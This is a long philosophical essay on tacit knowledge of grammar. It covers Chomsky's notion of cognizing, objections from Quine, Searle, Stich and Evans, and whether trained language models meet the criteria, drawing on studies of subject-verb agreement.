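# Tacit Knowledge of Grammar: The Criteria, and Whether Trained Neural Networks Meet Them

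## Following a rule, knowing a rule, and what a network stores

Tacit knowledge of grammar is the knowledge that many linguists attribute to ordinary speakers, who follow the rules of their language but cannot state them. A grammar in this sense is a finite system of rules that determines which strings of words are sentences and how those sentences are structured. The idea is prominent mainly because of the linguist Noam Chomsky, who holds that every speaker "cognizes" a grammar, a verb he adopted for the purpose. Philosophers have argued for more than half a century over whether attributing this knowledge to speakers explains anything and, if so, what must be true inside a speaker for the attribution to be correct. The debate now includes language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they too produce mostly grammatical text, though nobody gave them a grammar.

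### Agreement and attractors

English subject-verb agreement is a convenient test case because the rule is easy to state and a much cruder rule usually gives the same results. A third-person verb in the present tense agrees in number with the main noun of its subject, as in "the key is on the table" and "the keys are on the table". In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the main noun is "keys", and "cabinet" doesn't affect the verb's form even though it is closer to the verb. Linguists call a noun like "cabinet" an attractor, meaning a noun that comes between the main noun and the verb and differs in number from the main noun.

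A learner with no notion of a subject could make each verb agree with the nearest noun before it. This learner would get "the key is" right because the nearest noun is the subject. It would also get "alluvial soils carried in the floodwaters add nutrients" right, an example from Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, because "floodwaters" is plural like the subject, "soils". The learner would make mistakes only when the nearest noun is an attractor, a noun that differs in number from the subject. It would then produce "the keys to the cabinet is".

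Even an enormous corpus can contain relatively few sentences that distinguish the nearest-noun rule from the rule that a verb agrees with its subject. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (Linzen 2018) reports that 95% of the subject-verb pairs in a corpus of English Wikipedia have no attractor (a noun between subject and verb that differs in number from the subject), and only 0.25% have three or more. The nearest-noun rule gives the right verb for all of that 95%, and for some of the remainder by luck. In "the roses in the vase by the chairs are red", "vase" is an attractor, but "chairs" is nearer the verb and is plural like "roses". Linzen and colleagues had also trained a small network on only the nouns before each verb, in their original order, and it still picked the right number about 95% of the time.

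Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, used this overlap in an experiment. They filtered Wikipedia text to remove deeply nested sentences and those in which another noun phrase separates subject from verb, leaving text broadly compatible with either rule. They trained small language models on this text and tested them on English pairs such as "Dogs on the donkey play the cello" and "Dogs on the donkey plays the cello". On the main test set, the models rated the grammatical sentence likelier in 51 to 56% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%. When the first stage of training included English sentences of the missing kind, the figure rose to about 61%. The models were small, and the experimenters froze most of each network halfway through training, so these figures don't show how large systems behave. They do show that training text consistent with the subject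 rule is not enough for a learner of this type to acquire that rule.

Human speakers, who presumably do have the subject rule, make mistakes on the same sentences. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) cites experiments by Bock and Miller (1991) in which people asked to continue openings such as "the key to the cabinets" sometimes went on with "are". Neither an occasional wrong verb nor a long run of right ones therefore settles whether a speaker has the rule.

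### Conforming, being guided, and the state in between

Behaviour conforms to a rule when it fits the rule, whatever produces it. A falling stone conforms to the law of falling bodies, and the learner with the nearest-noun habit conforms to the subject rule on 95% of Wikipedia. Conforming to a rule is easy, and any stretch of behaviour conforms to many rules at once. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. It can be described as following the rule "pointy ears, cat; floppy ears, dog", or equally well as following a rule about slit and round pupils. A picture of a floppy-eared dog with slit pupils would separate the two descriptions. Even then, Budding observes, the remaining rule would only describe what the network does, not what inside it produces the behaviour.

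Someone learning English from a textbook has a much closer relation to the rule. She remembers that the third person singular takes an "-s", checks whether her subject is singular, and adds the letter. The rule is one of the causes of what she writes, and she can state it. Similarly, an expert system, a program that answers questions from a store of rules its programmers wrote, looks up the relevant rule and applies it. Budding calls this explicit knowledge.

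A native speaker of English who has never opened a grammar book may be unable to state the agreement rule, or may state it wrongly. Yet her speech seems to do more than happen to fit the rule, since she applies it to sentences she has never met before. Tacit knowledge is proposed as a state between merely fitting a rule and being able to state it. It is an internal state that explains why a person's behaviour fits the rule even though she cannot state it. Most of the difficulty is in saying how a rule that nobody has formulated can explain what a person does. Until someone does so, "tacit knowledge" names a state that we have not shown to exist.

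### Quine's challenge

The philosopher W. V. Quine made this complaint in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970). He asks the reader to imagine two systems of English grammar, one modelled on Latin and a more streamlined one by the linguist Otto Jespersen. The two are extensionally equivalent, meaning that their rules differ but they define the same infinite set of strings as English sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English by the Latinate system, boys at another learn it by Jespersen's, and they all end up sounding alike. Both systems fit the speech of all the boys, but each guides only the boys who learned it. Both also fit the speech of native English speakers but guide none of them, because for Quine a rule guides only people who know it and can state it.

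Chomsky's followers claimed that native speakers too have one particular system of rules somehow in mind. If that is right, then of two extensionally equivalent grammars, one may be the speaker's own and the other not, even though both generate exactly the right sentences. Quine asked what could make one of them the speaker's own.

A toy language shows how little the sentences themselves can settle. Let it have two nouns, "dogs" and "cats", and two verbs, "chase" and "fear", and consider these grammars:

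- Grammar 1: a sentence is a noun followed by a predicate, and a predicate is a verb followed by a noun.
- Grammar 2: a sentence is an opening followed by a noun, and an opening is a noun followed by a verb.

Both grammars allow the same eight sentences, but Grammar 1 divides "dogs chase cats" into "dogs" and "chase cats", while Grammar 2 divides it into "dogs chase" and "cats". Quine's version uses a schematic sentence ABC, which one grammar splits into AB and C and the other into A and BC. Quine argues that we can't settle the matter by asking native speakers which division is correct, because we have no independent grasp of what "correct" means in the question. We would be asking them for the thing we were trying to define.

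This is a harder problem than the one about attractors. The subject rule and the nearest-noun rule disagree about "the keys to the cabinet are", so a single well-chosen sentence can reveal that a speaker uses the wrong rule. Grammar 1 and Grammar 2 agree about every sentence, so even a speaker's verdicts on every string of English words wouldn't show a researcher which grammar the speaker uses.

One way to avoid this problem is to suppose that, unlike in my toy examples, any real grammar equivalent to the right one but appreciably different from it would be hopelessly complicated.

 

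Quine argues that this does not help Chomsky. If it is true, grammarians can go on picking the simplest system that generates the right sentences, and talk of unconscious rules adds nothing to their work. The claim about speakers has content only if there is more than one manageable system they could be following. Quine thinks it easy to believe that there is, since mathematicians often find quite different sets of axioms for the same theorems.

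Quine accepted that speakers have some unconscious, treelike way of putting sentences together. He thought this was trivial, since their repertoire is infinite and they cannot have learned each sentence separately. He objected to crediting them with one set of rules over an equivalent set without saying what the difference amounts to. He argued that any such difference must show up in what speakers are disposed to do, beyond their judgments about which strings are well formed, and suggested that it might lie in the transformations or inferences they accept. In the toy case, a speaker who moves readily from "dogs chase cats and wolves chase cats" to "dogs chase cats and wolves do too" seems to treat "chase cats" as a unit, which favours Grammar 1. The support is modest, because a defender of Grammar 2 can add rules that cover the new sentences as well.

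The philosopher Martin Davies separates two demands in Quine's complaint. One is to say what observations would be evidence that a speaker uses Grammar 1. The other is to say what her using it would consist in. Litmus paper illustrates the difference. Its turning red is evidence that a liquid is acid, but being acid consists in something about the liquid's chemistry, and a liquid can be acid without ever touching litmus paper. Similarly, a speaker's grammar might be a definite fact that her behaviour reveals only in part. Conversely, psychologists could gather suggestive data about how people process sentences without anyone having settled what the data are evidence of.

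For Quine, it makes sense to say that a speaker tacitly knows a grammar only if the claim is connected to her observable dispositions, so his demand for evidence shapes his account of what would make the claim true. Davies, following Gareth Evans, looks instead to the causes of the speaker's verdicts about sentences. Two grammars that generate the same sentences can therefore still differ in how well they match what goes on inside her.

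### What a language model stores

Neural networks change the balance between these two demands. Nobody can record every event in a speaker's brain while she chooses a verb, but an experimenter can record and alter every number in a network while it processes a sentence. It is hard to say which of those numbers, if any, amount to a rule.

A language model estimates how likely each word is to come next, given the words so far. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks.) After "the keys to the cabinet", it gives a probability to "are", "is" and every other item in its vocabulary. Researchers test subject-verb agreement by comparing the probabilities of "are" and "is". A chatbot produces text by repeating the prediction, adding a word each time.

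The network that makes these predictions consists of units and the connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that fixes how strongly one unit affects another. Each unit has an activation, a number that the network computes afresh for every input. In the simplest arrangement a unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*:

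*a* = *f*(*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *wₙaₙ*)

After training, the weights *w* are the same for every sentence, whereas the activations *a* last only while the network processes a particular input. So if a model has any standing knowledge of English, it has it in virtue of its weights. The activations are what those weights produce for an input such as "the keys to the cabinet".

The weights begin as random numbers, and training adjusts them. In Linzen's illustration, the network reads "the cat", predicts the next word, and then receives the actual word, "is". The training procedure changes the weights slightly to make "is" more probable in similar contexts. Nobody tells the network what a subject is or programs in a rule about verbs.

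Most current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer converts each word into a list of numbers, then passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. Every layer has two parts. The attention part lets the calculation at one word draw on the words before it, with learned weights determining how much each of them counts. The other part is an ordinary network of units that processes the result further. Attention makes it possible for "keys" to influence the verb across "to the cabinet", or across a much longer interruption. Whether "keys" does influence the verb in a given model depends on the weights that training produced.

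A network's weights are only numbers, so a researcher who reads through all of them looking for the agreement rule will find no line that mentions subjects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry describes the information in such networks as non-symbolic for this reason. Nor can the researcher work out what a single weight contributes in isolation. For example, if a unit receives activations of 0.5 and 2 over connections with weights 1 and −0.25, the sum is zero, and the positive weight appears to have no effect. If the second activation is halved, the sum is 0.25. A weight's effect depends on the network's other weights and activations, and these dependencies run through many layers of units and nonlinear functions.

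Distributed representation makes the problem harder. A network usually codes an item, such as the fact that a noun is plural, as a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many other items. The network may therefore have no unit that stands for "plural subject" and no weight used only for agreement.

Inspecting a network sometimes yields suggestive evidence. Linzen and colleagues examined a network of only fifty units, of an older type that reads a sentence one word at a time, trained specifically to predict whether a coming verb would be singular or plural. One unit tracked the number of the main subject, reset at the word "that", and then tracked the subject of the embedded clause, much as the agreement rule requires. In longer sentences this unit gradually lost the information that it was in an embedded clause, while another unit retained it. Even in a network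 this small, the researchers had to run carefully built sentences through it to find a partial division of labour. The language models in Michaelov and Arnett (2025), *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, have between 14 million and 410 million weights, which is small by present standards.

Michaelov and Arnett studied their models only through their behaviour. They tracked the models' agreement choices through training, using ten differently initialised versions of each size, and reported results separately for each sentence type. Early on, the models gave "is", the more common word, a higher probability than "are" almost regardless of the subject. Later they became sensitive to the noun just before the verb. Accuracy rose sharply on plain plural subjects, as in "the keys are", and fell sharply on singular subjects with a plural attractor, as in "the key to the cabinets is".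 At this stage the models conformed rather well to the subject rule on simple sentences while apparently doing something closer to matching the last noun. Performance then improved on every sentence type. Michaelov and Arnett describe their study as exploratory and leave open whether this later improvement reflects a general rule or sensitivity to longer and longer stretches of context.

Their results concern behaviour, so they cannot settle that question alone. The printout of weights does not settle it either, because a rule may be at work in the weights even if nobody can read it off them, just as a grammar may be at work in a brain even if no neurologist could find it written there. Answering the question requires a criterion that an internal state has to meet to count as tacit knowledge of a grammar, which is a philosophical matter, and then evidence about whether the weights of trained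 language models meet it, which is an empirical one.

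## Chomsky's claim that speakers cognize a grammar

Quine's 1970 complaint was directed at the claim in Chomsky (1965), *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, that "every speaker of a language has mastered and internalized a generative grammar". A generative grammar is a set of fully explicit rules that assign a structure to each sentence without relying on an intelligent reader to fill anything in. Chomsky called a speaker's knowledge of her language her competence, and her actual use of it her performance. Performance is also affected by memory, attention and chance errors, so someone who continues "the key to the cabinets" with "are" may have internalized the correct grammar and made a mistake in using it.

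Performance can also fall short on sentences that the grammar allows. One of Chomsky's examples is a sentence whose subject is "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out", which few people understand at first hearing. He counted it as grammatical because the rules interpret it as they do easier sentences, and he attributed the difficulty to factors such as limited memory. Distinguishing grammar from performance is reasonable, but it also makes the claim harder to refute, since a linguist can attribute almost any mistake to performance.

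Chomsky held that most of the rules concern mental processes that speakers cannot become conscious of, and that a speaker's opinions about her own grammar may be wrong. He compared the study of grammar to the study of vision, which aims to explain what a person sees and not just what she says she sees. He also denied that a grammar is a model of a speaker or a hearer. If a grammar derives a sentence in six steps, it doesn't follow that anyone goes through six steps to say it. The grammar describes what the speaker knows, and a separate theory of performance has to explain how she uses that knowledge. This leaves much open about what in the speaker corresponds to the rules.

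### Why "cognize"

Many philosophers objected to the word "knowledge". Someone who knows a thing in the ordinary sense has usually thought about it, would assert it if asked, and can understand a statement of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* takes these features from the philosopher Stephen Stich, and speakers' relation to grammatical rules rarely has any of them. Johnson and Lepore give an example in *Knowledge and Semantic Competence*. "John doubted that any senators were drunk" is grammatical, but "John believed that any senators were drunk" isn't. English speakers hear the difference, but most couldn't state a principle that explains it.

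By the late 1970s Chomsky was offering the verb "cognize" to anyone who objected to "know", without withdrawing his claim. A reviewer of his *Rules and Representations* (1980) in The New York Review of Books described him as irritated by the quibble. In that book Chomsky explained that cognizing has the structure and character of knowledge, except that what a person cognizes may be inaccessible to consciousness, and in the interesting cases is.

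Chomsky applied "cognize" to particular facts, rules and innate principles. For example, a speaker cognizes that "the keys to the cabinet is on the table" is not a sentence. She also cognizes the rules from which such facts follow, including the rule that a verb agrees with its subject, and the innate principles, which Chomsky calls universal grammar, that enabled her to acquire those rules. Chomsky (1975), in *Reflections on language*, had described these principles as a fixed schematism within which a child builds a grammar from meagre evidence. On his account, the schematism favours rules that refer to the structure of a sentence. If he is right, a child will not seriously consider the rule that a verb agrees with the nearest noun, even though it fits most of what she hears. An infant who has not yet spoken would also already cognize the schematism.

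In ordinary English, we can say that a speaker knows the particular facts, since any speaker can report that the sentence about the keys is wrong. It is much less natural to say that she knows the rules, and least natural to say that she knows the schematism. Chomsky used one verb, "cognize", for all three because he took them to belong to one explanation, in which the speaker judges the sentence wrong because she cognizes the rule, and has the rule because of the schematism. Most of his critics accept that speakers know the facts but object to the claim that they cognize the rules.

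### Knowledge and ability

Philosophers commonly distinguish knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something. If Sophie knows that Paris is the capital of France, she stands in some relation to a proposition. If she knows how to swim, she has a practical ability and needn't have any view about the propositions that describe her strokes. Anthony Kenny, a philosopher in the tradition of Wittgenstein, wrote that "To know a language is to have an ability", namely to speak, understand and perhaps read it (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Michael Dummett also held a version of this view. On this account a grammar describes what speakers can do, and they needn't have its rules in mind.

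One argument for the ability view is that knowing a proposition requires understanding a language in which to express it. If so, explaining a child's understanding of English by her knowledge of propositions about English is circular. The argument isn't convincing against Chomsky, because it assumes that the child would have to hold the rules in English. Her brain might encode them in some other form that she didn't have to learn.

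Chomsky objects to the ability view because a speaker's ability can change while their knowledge of the language stays the same. In *Language and Problems of Knowledge*, a lecture he gave in Madrid in 1986, he imagines that Jones takes a course in public speaking and becomes much better at speaking and understanding English, but learns nothing new about the language.

Chomsky then imagines that Smith, an English speaker, loses the ability to speak and understand through Parkinson's disease, and that the drug L-Dopa restores it. If knowing English just is being able to use it, Smith lost all his knowledge of English and then got it back from a drug, without hearing any English. Yet a Japanese speaker who took the same drug would have recovered Japanese. Chomsky concludes that something specific to English remained intact in Smith throughout, and that the natural name for it is knowledge of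 English. He does not claim that L-Dopa really works this way, because his argument requires only that the story could be true.

Kenny had replied to a parallel case, in which an aphasic loses all use of language and recovers it when the injury recedes. By Chomsky's account, Kenny held that the patient had the ability, or capacity, all along, although he could not speak or understand. Kenny added that a patient who never recovered would not have had it. Chomsky objects that Kenny has replaced the ordinary notion of ability with a new one, "K-ability", which, like knowledge, remains when ability is lost and does not change when ability improves. The claim that knowledge is K-ability is then true by definition and uninformative.

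Kenny's position involves more than a change of definition, because elsewhere he distinguishes an ability from its vehicle, the physical ingredient that gives something the ability. Alcohol, for example, is the vehicle of whisky's power to intoxicate. A defender of Kenny could say that what survived in Smith was the vehicle of his English, and that Chomsky has mistaken it for the knowledge. Chomsky's lecture contains an answer to this too. If someone prefers to say that the knowledge vanished and something else remained, he argues, then a theory of language ought to study that something else.

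Chomsky seems to have the better of this exchange, but the story establishes less than he wants. If it is coherent, then some lasting state specific to English is distinct from the ability to use English, whatever we call that state. The story doesn't show that the state is a system of rules, because a large store of habits could also become unusable during an illness and usable again with the right drug.

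Dummett, one of the ability theorists, came to think that speaking a language is unlike swimming. A person who can't swim still knows what swimming is and can try it, but a person who knows no Spanish can't even try to speak it, because she doesn't know what would count as doing so. Chomsky argued that even riding a bicycle involves a cognitive element, since a cyclist might lose the ability through a brain injury and later recover that same ability. Cognizing therefore falls somewhere between knowing-that and knowing-how. What a speaker cognizes has a content from which facts about sentences follow, as with knowing-that, but she usually cannot state it and shows it mainly in what she does, as with knowing-how.

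### Reasons

A person who knows something, as opposed to guessing it, usually has some justification, and speakers have none for the rules of their grammar. Chomsky agrees that they have none. In his view, knowledge of language grows in a child much as she grows arms rather than wings, with experience triggering the growth and selecting among a limited range of options. She does not arrive at it by induction or by any reliable procedure, and it is not based on good reasons in any useful sense. He concludes that philosophers are wrong to build justification into their theory of knowledge.

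This answer is persuasive for particular facts. An English speaker knows that "the child seems sleeping" is defective and knows what it means, and she would be baffled if asked for her evidence. It would be odd to deny that she knows the sentence is defective. But she can state this fact, believe it and act on it, and she cannot do any of that with the grammatical rule behind it.

The philosopher Tim Thornton gives the strongest form of the objection in *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning* (2020). He criticises later accounts than Chomsky's, and they concern knowledge of meaning, but the point also applies to syntax. Thornton allows that speakers may know what individual sentences mean, but denies that they know the theory from which a philosopher derives those meanings, because they need not grasp its concepts and do not greet a statement of it with "Yes of course". A person can cite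 ordinary knowledge as a reason, defend it and reconsider it. Tacit knowledge of a theory, as its defenders define it, has no connection with reasons, justification or concepts, so Thornton concludes that "it isn't any form of knowledge".

This is hard to dispute as a point about the English word "knowledge", and Chomsky had already offered to give the word up. But if cognizing a rule doesn't involve reasons and concepts, "she cognizes the rule" can no longer be explained by "she knows the rule". It needs its own definition, one that excludes a falling stone, which also behaves as a law requires.

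### Consciousness

A common objection replaces the stone with digestion. The stomach accepts some foods and rejects others, and people don't know how it does so. If sorting sentences without being able to explain how is evidence of tacit knowledge, people should also have tacit knowledge of a theory of digestion. John Searle has made versions of this argument. Johnson and Lepore report the usual reply, that the best theory of language explains what speakers do partly by rules represented inside them, while the best theory of digestion needs no such representation. Understanding a language also produces beliefs, such as the belief that the Italian "Sta nevicando" means that it is snowing, and digestion does not.

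In *Consciousness, Explanatory Inversion, and Cognitive Science* (1990), Searle argues that an unconscious state can have a content only if its owner could in principle become conscious of it. A thought presents its object under some aspect. For example, one can want water without wanting H₂O, although the same liquid would satisfy both wants. Searle holds that only conscious thought settles which aspect is in play, and that facts about neurons or behaviour do not. On this view, the rules of universal grammar fail the condition because nobody could become aware of following them. Searle concludes that such cases involve only brain processes and the function they serve, with no unconscious rule-following. He compares a linguist who adds rules to someone who explains a plant's turning to the sun by its wish for light.

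As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Thomas Nagel had earlier suggested a milder condition, modelled on psychoanalysis. A patient may deny a motive and later recognise it "from the inside" as his own, without inferring it from his behaviour. Nagel thought that speakers often recognise a well-formulated rule of grammar in the same way, and that we may credit them with knowing a rule if they could do so. But as Stich replied, most of the rules that linguists propose are too abstract and technical for that. A speaker might well recognise the rule that verbs agree with their subjects, but is unlikely to recognise the principle behind the sentences about drunken senators.

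Chomsky rejects any such condition. Sciences explain things by whatever states their best theories require, and he sees no reason to restrict a theory of the mind to states that could in principle become conscious, particularly when nobody has made clear what "in principle" permits. This is a fair reply to the demand for consciousness, but it doesn't fully answer Searle's question about what fixes the content of an unconscious state. As in Quine's challenge, the state might represent the rules of Grammar 1 or those of Grammar 2, and appealing to the best theory doesn't help until someone says what would make one attribution better than the other.

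### Correction

Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, two more philosophers in Wittgenstein's tradition, attacked the notion of an unknown rule in *Language, Sense and Nonsense* (1984). They argued that a rule is something people use to justify, correct and explain what they do. If a chess player moves a bishop along a row, her opponent can cite the rule to correct her, and she can cite it herself to defend a move or teach a child. Nobody can use a rule in these ways if no speaker has ever formulated it. Baker and Hacker concluded that the linguist has found a pattern in people's speech and mistaken it for a rule that guides them.

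Chomsky replies that practices of correction are not his subject. He points out that many English speakers take "livid" to mean "flushed", because they learned it from "livid with rage", while the dictionary gives "pale". These speakers are wrong by ordinary usage, and would be even if they were 95% of the population. He thinks such judgments reflect authority and social class and reveal nothing about the system in a speaker's head. He also imagines a disease that kills everyone over five. Whatever the surviving children spoke would become a normal human language, although people described them as only on their way to English while the adults were alive.

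The children's case is a good answer to the idea that grammar depends on enforcement, but Baker and Hacker can still point out that speakers correct themselves. Someone who says "the keys to the cabinet is" and immediately changes it to "are" seems to hold herself to a standard. Chomsky can say that she noticed her performance failed to match her own internalized grammar. He then has to explain why that grammar sets the standard, when it is only one of the causes of what she says and the slip had internal causes too.

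Saul Kripke's interpretation of Wittgenstein raises a related problem for all rules, since it holds that no fact about a person settles which rule she has been following. Cain (2005), in *Confronting Philosophical Objections to Chomskyan Linguistics*, answers both Kripke and Quine by appealing to the causal factors that underlie our linguistic abilities. This seems the right approach, but it means accepting that the words "rule" and "cognize" explain nothing until somebody specifies the causes.

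### Having a language

Some of the trouble comes from the phrase "knowledge of a grammar", which suggests that the speaker is separate from the information known. In the Madrid lecture, Chomsky admitted that he had used "grammar" both for the linguist's theory and for the thing in the speaker that the theory describes, and that this had caused confusion even though he had always said he was doing it. There, and in his book *Knowledge of Language* (1986), he reserved "grammar" for the theory and called the thing described an I-language. The "I" suggests "internalized" and "intensional". He used "E-language" for a language understood as a set of sentences or other objects outside the mind, and he doubted that any science needed this notion.

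"Intensional" here means that the procedure matters as well as its results. Two machines may both add any pair of numbers below 100. One adds the units, carries if necessary, and then adds the tens. The other looks up the answer in a stored table. The machines are alike in extension because they give the same sums, but they differ in intension because they use different procedures. Likewise, if a speaker's I-language is a procedure of the kind Grammar 1 describes, Grammar 2 is false of her even though it allows the same sentences.

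In later writings Chomsky identified the adult state of the language faculty with this generative procedure. The speaker has the I-language as she has a visual system. The faculty is not a store of information about the procedure, and she need not stand in any further relation to it. Chomsky has remarked that English speakers happen to talk of "knowing" a language, where speakers of closely related languages talk of having or speaking one. On this view she needs no justification for her I-language, just as nobody needs grounds for having a visual system. Her I-language also cannot be false, because there is no independent English for it to misdescribe. She can still be wrong about it, for example if she claims never to say "who" where a schoolbook requires "whom" when in fact she does.

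Interpreters disagree about whether this was a change of mind. Jerry Fodor took the hypothesis of a language faculty to be about propositions that the speaker cognizes. John Collins argued against that reading in *Faculty Disputes* (2004) and described the faculty as an abstractly specified, non-propositional structure that links sound and meaning. In 2006, Robert Matthews also doubted that linguistic competence consists in knowing the propositions of a grammar. He had earlier given the name "Received View" to the doctrine that a speaker has an explicit internal representation of the rules and uses it when she talks.

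The texts offer some support to both sides. In 1980 Chomsky wrote of rules that a speaker cognizes and from which facts follow, which sounds very much like a relation to propositions, and in the Madrid lecture he still called the I-language a "system of knowledge". But he also explained in that lecture that by "mind" he meant the brain described at some level of abstraction. He compared mental representations to valence in nineteenth-century chemistry, which described matter correctly before anyone knew the underlying physics. If that is all he ever meant by "represented", he mainly changed his vocabulary, but if his earlier explanations depended on speakers drawing consequences from the rules, he gave up a substantive claim. Either way, a defender of the later view has to explain which features of a brain make it an instance of one procedure rather than another with the same results.

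### Rules represented and rules embodied

In *Ignorance of Language* (2006), Michael Devitt takes Chomsky's talk of represented rules literally, as the thesis that a speaker has an unconscious attitude to rules that her language faculty represents. He finds no significant evidence for this thesis. He also draws a useful distinction between representing a rule and merely embodying it. A system represents a rule if something inside it stands for the rule, as a line of code does in a computer that reads the line and acts on it. A system embodies a rule if it is built to operate by the rule, whether or not anything inside it stands for the rule. For example, a mechanical adding machine with toothed wheels embodies the rule for carrying. When the units wheel passes nine, a tooth pushes the tens wheel forward one place, though no part of the machine stands for the rule.

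Devitt, who regards competence as a skill, thinks that speakers could embody the rules by which they process language without representing any of them. He adds that the embodied rules needn't be the ones in the grammar. A chess player's thinking must yield only legal moves, but the steps in that thinking are not rules of chess. Similarly, the processes in a speaker may reliably produce grammatical sentences without applying the rules of the grammar.

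On Devitt's distinction, speakers might embody the rules of a grammar without consulting an internal statement of them. Showing that speakers consult no such statement therefore does not show that their speech merely happens to fit the rules. Likewise, a language model might embody grammatical rules even if its weights contain no readable statement of them.

Embodiment is easy to see in the adding machine because we can watch the wheel and tooth carry. The machine with the stored table gives the same sums but embodies no rule for carrying. To credit a speaker with an embodied rule of grammar, we would need to know that her brain is like the first machine in this respect, and we cannot learn that from her sentences alone.

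## Why stored grammar differs from belief

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, argues that a speaker whose brain stores a rule of grammar need not believe the rule, even unconsciously. He uses the word "subdoxastic" for psychological states that help to produce a person's beliefs but are not beliefs themselves.

One of Stich's examples comes from vision. Julesz, a psychologist, showed people a random pattern of black and white dots, one copy to each eye. The pattern looked flat when the copies were identical, but when he shifted a section of one copy sideways, people saw that section in front of or behind the rest. They believed that some dots looked nearer but could not say why. Something in them must have registered the difference between the copies, though it would be odd to say they had a belief about it. Stich thinks grammar may work the same way. Someone who hears a new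 sentence simply comes to believe that it is grammatical, because of states that store information about her language.

### Access and inferential integration

People can normally report their beliefs when asked, and the belief will usually come to mind even if paralysis prevents an answer. Speakers cannot report the rules of their grammar, and Stich remarks that writing a grammar would be much less work if they had access to them. Psychoanalysts describe beliefs that patients cannot report, but they attribute this to a mechanism that blocks access, and Stich makes an exception for such cases. There is no sign that anything blocks speakers' access to their grammar.

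Another of Stich's examples shows a second difference besides lack of access, which is isolation from a person's other beliefs. The psychologist E. H. Hess showed men two photographs of a girl that were identical except that he had enlarged her pupils in one. The men found her more attractive in that one but couldn't say what was different about it. Some of them might have noticed the pupils if he had asked about them, so the information was not completely inaccessible. Stich still denies that they already believed the pupils were larger, because the information was not connected to the rest of their beliefs. For example, a man who also came to believe that her earlobes were enlarged would not have concluded that several of her features were.

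Stich calls this connection inferential integration. A belief can combine with almost any other belief to produce further ones. To show that a stored rule of grammar can't, he imagines some rule *r* and a person of whom two things are true:

1. Her language-processing mechanism stores *r*.
2. She believes that if *r*, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken.

Suppose a speaker's language system stores a rule *r* that she doesn't believe, and she believes that if *r* is true, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She will not conclude that he is. If she believed *r*, even wrongly, she probably would. The logic is the same in both cases, but the reasoning that uses her beliefs has no access to the stored rule. The rule helps to produce beliefs about what people have said and about which sentences are grammatical, but it leads to little else.

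The example shows only how a stored rule would differ from a belief. Stich assumes for the sake of argument that speakers store rules, but he suspects that they don't.

Gilbert Harman's view of perception seems to remove the distinction between stored grammar and belief. Perceivers work out how far away things are from cues such as overlap and texture, and Harman thought this was inference all the way back to the stimulation of the retina. Since he also held that we infer only from what we believe, he counted retinal stimulations as beliefs. The same reasoning would make stored rules of grammar beliefs. Stich accepts that something very like inference may go on at these levels, but denies that only beliefs can take part in it. He also asks what someone with a stimulated retina is supposed to believe. Harman answered that the belief might be impossible to put into words, which Stich reasonably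 takes as an admission that these states differ from ordinary beliefs. If we called them all beliefs, we would need a new word for the ones that people can report and reason with.

### Evans's rat

A rat that has been sick after eating a certain food will avoid it, and we might casually say that the rat believes the food is poisonous. Gareth Evans used this case in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981) to show what more a belief involves, and Wright (1986) elaborates on it in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* A person who believes that a substance is poisonous may avoid it, keep it from her family, or give it to them. She may take small daily doses to build up resistance, a larger dose to get out of an obligation, or enough to kill herself. Her belief can serve indefinitely many projects, and what she does with it depends on her other beliefs and desires.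 The rat just avoids the food. Wright says that we might begin to take talk of its beliefs seriously if it moved the food to a rival's feeding place, kept its young away from it and put some in the experimenter's tea.

Evans thought that stored rules of language resemble the rat's state. A speaker who knows what a whole sentence means can use this knowledge to inform people, lie to them or keep something from them. A rule about one word, or one way of combining words, seems to have only one use, which is to help the speaker form beliefs about the sentences it applies to. Wright can't find a desire that leads the speaker to use the rule this way, or say what the speaker would do with it if she wanted something else. Evans and Wright mainly discuss rules of meaning, but in a passage quoted in *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning*, Evans includes rules of syntax too. He describes the state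 as "inferentially insulated from the rest of the subject's thoughts and beliefs".

John Campbell objected that some ordinary knowledge, such as knowing the plot of *Bleak House*, doesn't serve many projects either. Wright replies that what matters is whether behaviour varies with a person's other beliefs and desires. A reader who knows the plot can tell it to a friend, lie about it in an exam or keep quiet to avoid spoiling it. A speaker doesn't seem able to use a rule such as subject-verb agreement in these varied ways, at least while she is unable to state it.

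### Concepts

Martin Davies adds a third difference, which is that a believer must have the concepts that make up what she believes. Nobody can believe that a verb agrees with its subject without the concept of a subject. A four-year-old who says "the dogs are barking" may lack that concept, yet something in her brain may distinguish subjects from other nouns and use the distinction to choose the verb. Philosophers call the content of such a state nonconceptual. A theorist needs the concept of a subject to say what the state represents, but the child can be in the state without it. Similarly, the people in Julesz's experiment did not need to know anything about retinas.

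How much this adds depends on what it takes to have a concept. If it takes only a reliable ability to treat subjects differently from other nouns, the child already has the concept of a subject, and the difference disappears. If she must also be able to use the concept in many kinds of thoughts, such as wondering whether every language has subjects, she doesn't have it. But that requirement looks much like inferential integration, applied to the parts of a belief instead of the whole.

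### Compartments

Real beliefs are less integrated than this suggests. In *Seeing and Believing* (2008), Andy Egan argues that people's beliefs are divided into compartments, and that different compartments guide them in different situations. David Lewis, for example, wrote that he used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel.

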